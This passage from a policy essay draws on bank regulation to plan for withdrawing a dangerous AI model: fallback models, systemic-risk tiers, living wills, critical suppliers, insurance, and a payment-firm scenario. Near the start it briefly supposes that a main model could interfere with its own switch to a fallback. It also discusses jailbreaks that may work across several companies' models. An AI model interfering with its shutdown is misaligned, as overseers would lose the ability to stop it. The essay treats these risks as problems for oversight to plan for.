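- How long can each service stop? A student can wait a day for an AI tutor, but a self-driving car may not have seconds. When GPT-4 began producing nonsense in early 2024, OpenAI took about seven hours to fix it.
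- How much worse is the older model at the customer's task, and can staff make up the difference?
- Does the jailbreak or fault in the main model also affect the older one?
- Could the main model interfere with the switch? The provider might have to keep the fallback on separate systems.

The loss of quality depends on how far back the provider has to go. Suppose the newest model fails at 5% of a company's tasks, and failures double with each earlier generation. The previous model fails at 10%, and the model three generations back fails at 40%. A fallback is much less useful if every recent model is under suspicion. Switching to an older model also can't stop a stolen copy of the newer one from running on somebody else's computers.

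### Duties that rise with importance

The Basel Committee requires the banks on its list to hold extra equity of 1% to 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets, depending on their scores. The bank that scored 140 in the earlier example would need 1%. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar tier for AI. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry.

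A company would enter the top tier if its failure would seriously affect others, for example because many systems depended on its models. It would then face stricter safety requirements. Three measures would help set the controls on each model:

- **Possible damage.** The regulator multiplies the computing power used to train the model by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach into other systems.
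- **Testing.** Hours of expert testing count for more if the testers are independent and have full access. In Mehta's illustration, an hour with only ordinary customer access counts for a fifth of an hour with full access.
- **Robustness.** This measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules when testers attack it or give it long tasks.

A model trained with 100 units of computing power, with an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 40 for possible damage (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). If the company connects it to more systems and its reach rises to 1, the score doubles to 80. The company might then have to cut the model's network access, slow its deployment or pay for another audit.

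A government coordinator would also look for problems that several companies share. Warning signs would include the same jailbreak working at two companies within a reporting period, or several companies' models crossing a danger threshold at about the same time. The coordinator would pass reports to specialist groups, which would have plans ready for isolating a system or revoking access to it. Requirements would tighten across the industry when AI capabilities were improving unusually fast.

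Companies could manipulate these scores. Banks manipulated their estimates when regulators let them assess their own risks, so the Basel rules now limit how far an estimate can fall below the standard calculation. AI scores would be harder to check because there are no accounts to audit, and Mehta accepts that the scores could give false assurance.

Mehta suggests that American companies report to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which also acted against Fable 5. A company that expects its reports to lead to a shutdown has a reason to report less. Mehta recognizes that a coordinator could abuse its power and proposes court review and a law that expires unless Congress renews it.

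The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally, so it would give officials earlier warning but would not keep customers' services running. A regulator could use the same tiers to protect those services, for example by requiring only the most important providers to test a fallback with their customers.

### Making customers plan for a loss

British financial regulators already require firms to plan for losing a supplier. A bank must list its important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that these rules cover AI but that many firms seem to leave it out of their plans. The staff who check whether a model is fair and accurate rarely work with the staff who plan for outages.

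Shelby ranks a firm's AI systems by how much a service depends on them and how easily the firm could replace them. A customer service chatbot may be important, but a firm that still has a staffed call center can manage without it. A model that monitors payments belongs in the most dangerous group if the firm has scrapped the fixed rules that the model replaced. Plans often name human staff as the fallback, but Shelby calls this fallback "fictional" if those people have left or forgotten how to do the work.

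In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they knew their suppliers' systems deeply, while 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). About 100 firms completed the survey, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships they reported (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

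A firm can't reduce this concentration alone. If 100 firms all name the same backup provider, that provider may not have the capacity to serve them all. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that frontier AI is deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers.

The British Treasury can therefore designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which puts its most important services to finance under regulators' oversight. It designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. It added five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI company like OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft also sell AI models. Financial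 firms must still manage the risk of losing any of these suppliers.

These rules aim to keep services running rather than to stop dangerous ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, lists the "power to stop" among ten gaps in British AI regulation. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

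### Shutdown plans and outside operators

Mehta also proposes a version of banks' living wills for AI companies, with plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing such a plan might reveal that a company relies on the model to guard its own data centers. A useful plan would state who can order a shutdown, which customers move to the fallback first, and who pays for the computers if the company runs out of money.

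A company can abandon a voluntary plan. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause in some circumstances, but the company replaced them in February 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

An outside operator could carry out the plan if the company refused. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies refuse to run models that break the rules and disable ones that are out of control. Amazon's cloud business showed this is practical when it cut off Fable 5, though at Anthropic's request. An outside operator could also run the fallback model if its maker went bankrupt, much as the Official Receiver kept Carillion's services going. The operator would need staff who knew how to run the model and its own copy of it, which thieves could target.

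Cloud companies would be poor judges of when to shut off an AI provider. Some have invested in the AI companies they serve, and some AI developers own their own data centers. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but it can't verify many details of a model without access to the customer's code and data. It could carry out a shutdown order, but a government agency would need to decide when to give one.

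### Insurance that rewards preparation

American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than it covers, they must all contribute. Their specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on the results. Trout wants a law requiring leading AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a similar specialist, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. They would not be allowed to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

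Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for $10 billion and thinks the chance of a full claim is 3% a year. It must charge at least $300 million a year. If a well-tested fallback cuts the chance to 2%, the company can save $100 million a year, which may pay for the tests. A flat fee gives no such reward, and Trout expects compensation funds that charge one, such as the American fund for oil spills, to create the worst moral hazard.

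Insurers would struggle to set the right premium for an unfamiliar disaster. Trout finds that they price rare events fairly well when they know what to look for, but the September 11 attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns took them by surprise. In the example, $10 billion would cover only 0.1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. An insurer could stop a dangerous model by canceling its cover only if the law required the model to be insured.

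### A payment firm loses its model overnight

Suppose a British payment firm handles 2 million payments a day, and simple rules flag 20,000 of them as possible fraud. An AI model clears 19,000 of these and sends the other 1,000 to 20 employees, who can each check 50 a day. The provider then switches the model off at two in the morning.

If nobody has prepared, 19,000 payments are still waiting at the end of the first day. The firm must either delay its customers' payments or let some fraud through. After 30 days the backlog would reach 570,000 payments, although the firm would probably have found another model by then.

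An older model might clear 17,000 of the flagged payments a day, which would leave 3,000 for people to check. The firm's 20 reviewers could handle only 1,000, so it would need 40 more trained employees it could move from other work. Without the older model, all 60 people would still leave 17,000 payments unchecked every day.

| Measure | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|
| Safe fallback | Older model clears 17,000 flagged payments | Firm works with a weaker model while the provider repairs the main one |
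| Resilience planning | 40 trained employees join the reviewers | Firm keeps them on the work and tests another supplier |
| Stricter duties for important providers | Provider has already tested the switch with its customers | Officials check whether other companies' models have the same fault |
| Living will and outside operator | An official knows whom to call, and a cloud company can carry out the order | Fallback keeps running even if the provider goes bankrupt |
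| Insurance | Little changes | Insurer may pay claims and inspect the repaired model |

A hospital group might have much less time. If its model checks drug doses, pharmacists have to take over within minutes, because many patients can't wait a day for their medicine.

### Would officials use the plans?

Officials could leave an AI shutdown plan unused, just as Swiss officials did with the plan to bail in Credit Suisse. But an AI provider can rehearse its plan more realistically than a bank can. It could move real customers to an older model for an hour every month, whereas a regulator can't wipe out a healthy bank's shareholders to test a bail-in plan.

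Suppose an untested fallback has a 60% chance of working. With the earlier figures, withdrawal causes $20 billion of disruption if the fallback works and $70 billion if it fails, or $40 billion on average. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 0.4% a year. If drills raise the fallback's chance of working to 95%, the average disruption falls to $22.5 billion and the threshold to about 0.23%. Drills would therefore strengthen the case for withdrawal even if officials remained free to ignore the plan. Stern recommended similar measures for banks.

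Drills are expensive, though, and companies will be tempted to skip them. Shelby expects a similar temptation at call centers, where a firm may cut too many staff for its fallback to work. Regulators would have to watch the drills as well as read the plans.

If switching off a model causes little disruption, a government can also more easily shut one down for bad reasons, such as punishing a company that has criticized it. Quick court review would help, perhaps with the same 24-hour deadline that courts have when a financial firm objects to an FDIC takeover.

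### What if the fallback has the same fault?

An older model may have learned from the same data and by the same methods as the newer model it replaces. Even Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the most worrying result of the Fable 5 jailbreak. If that result had been dangerous, moving customers to an older model would not have removed the danger.

If there is a 50% chance that the fallback has the same fault and is just as dangerous, switching to it removes only half the hazard on average. The threshold for withdrawal then doubles, from 0.2% to 0.4% a year. A weaker fallback might do less harm with the same fault, which would make switching more worthwhile. Officials would know more about the risk if Mehta's coordinator had already checked whether the same jailbreak worked on several companies' models.

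If every suitable model is dangerous, customers need a fallback that does not use a model. The payment firm's 60 reviewers could check the 3,000 largest flagged payments and let the other 17,000 through. If 2% of those were fraudulent, at an average of £100 each, the firm would lose £34,000 a day, or about £1 million a month, which a firm of that size could probably afford for a while.

A hospital could not accept a similar error rate in drug doses. It would need enough pharmacists to check every dose, and they would have to keep doing some of the checks while the model was working so that they didn't lose the skill.
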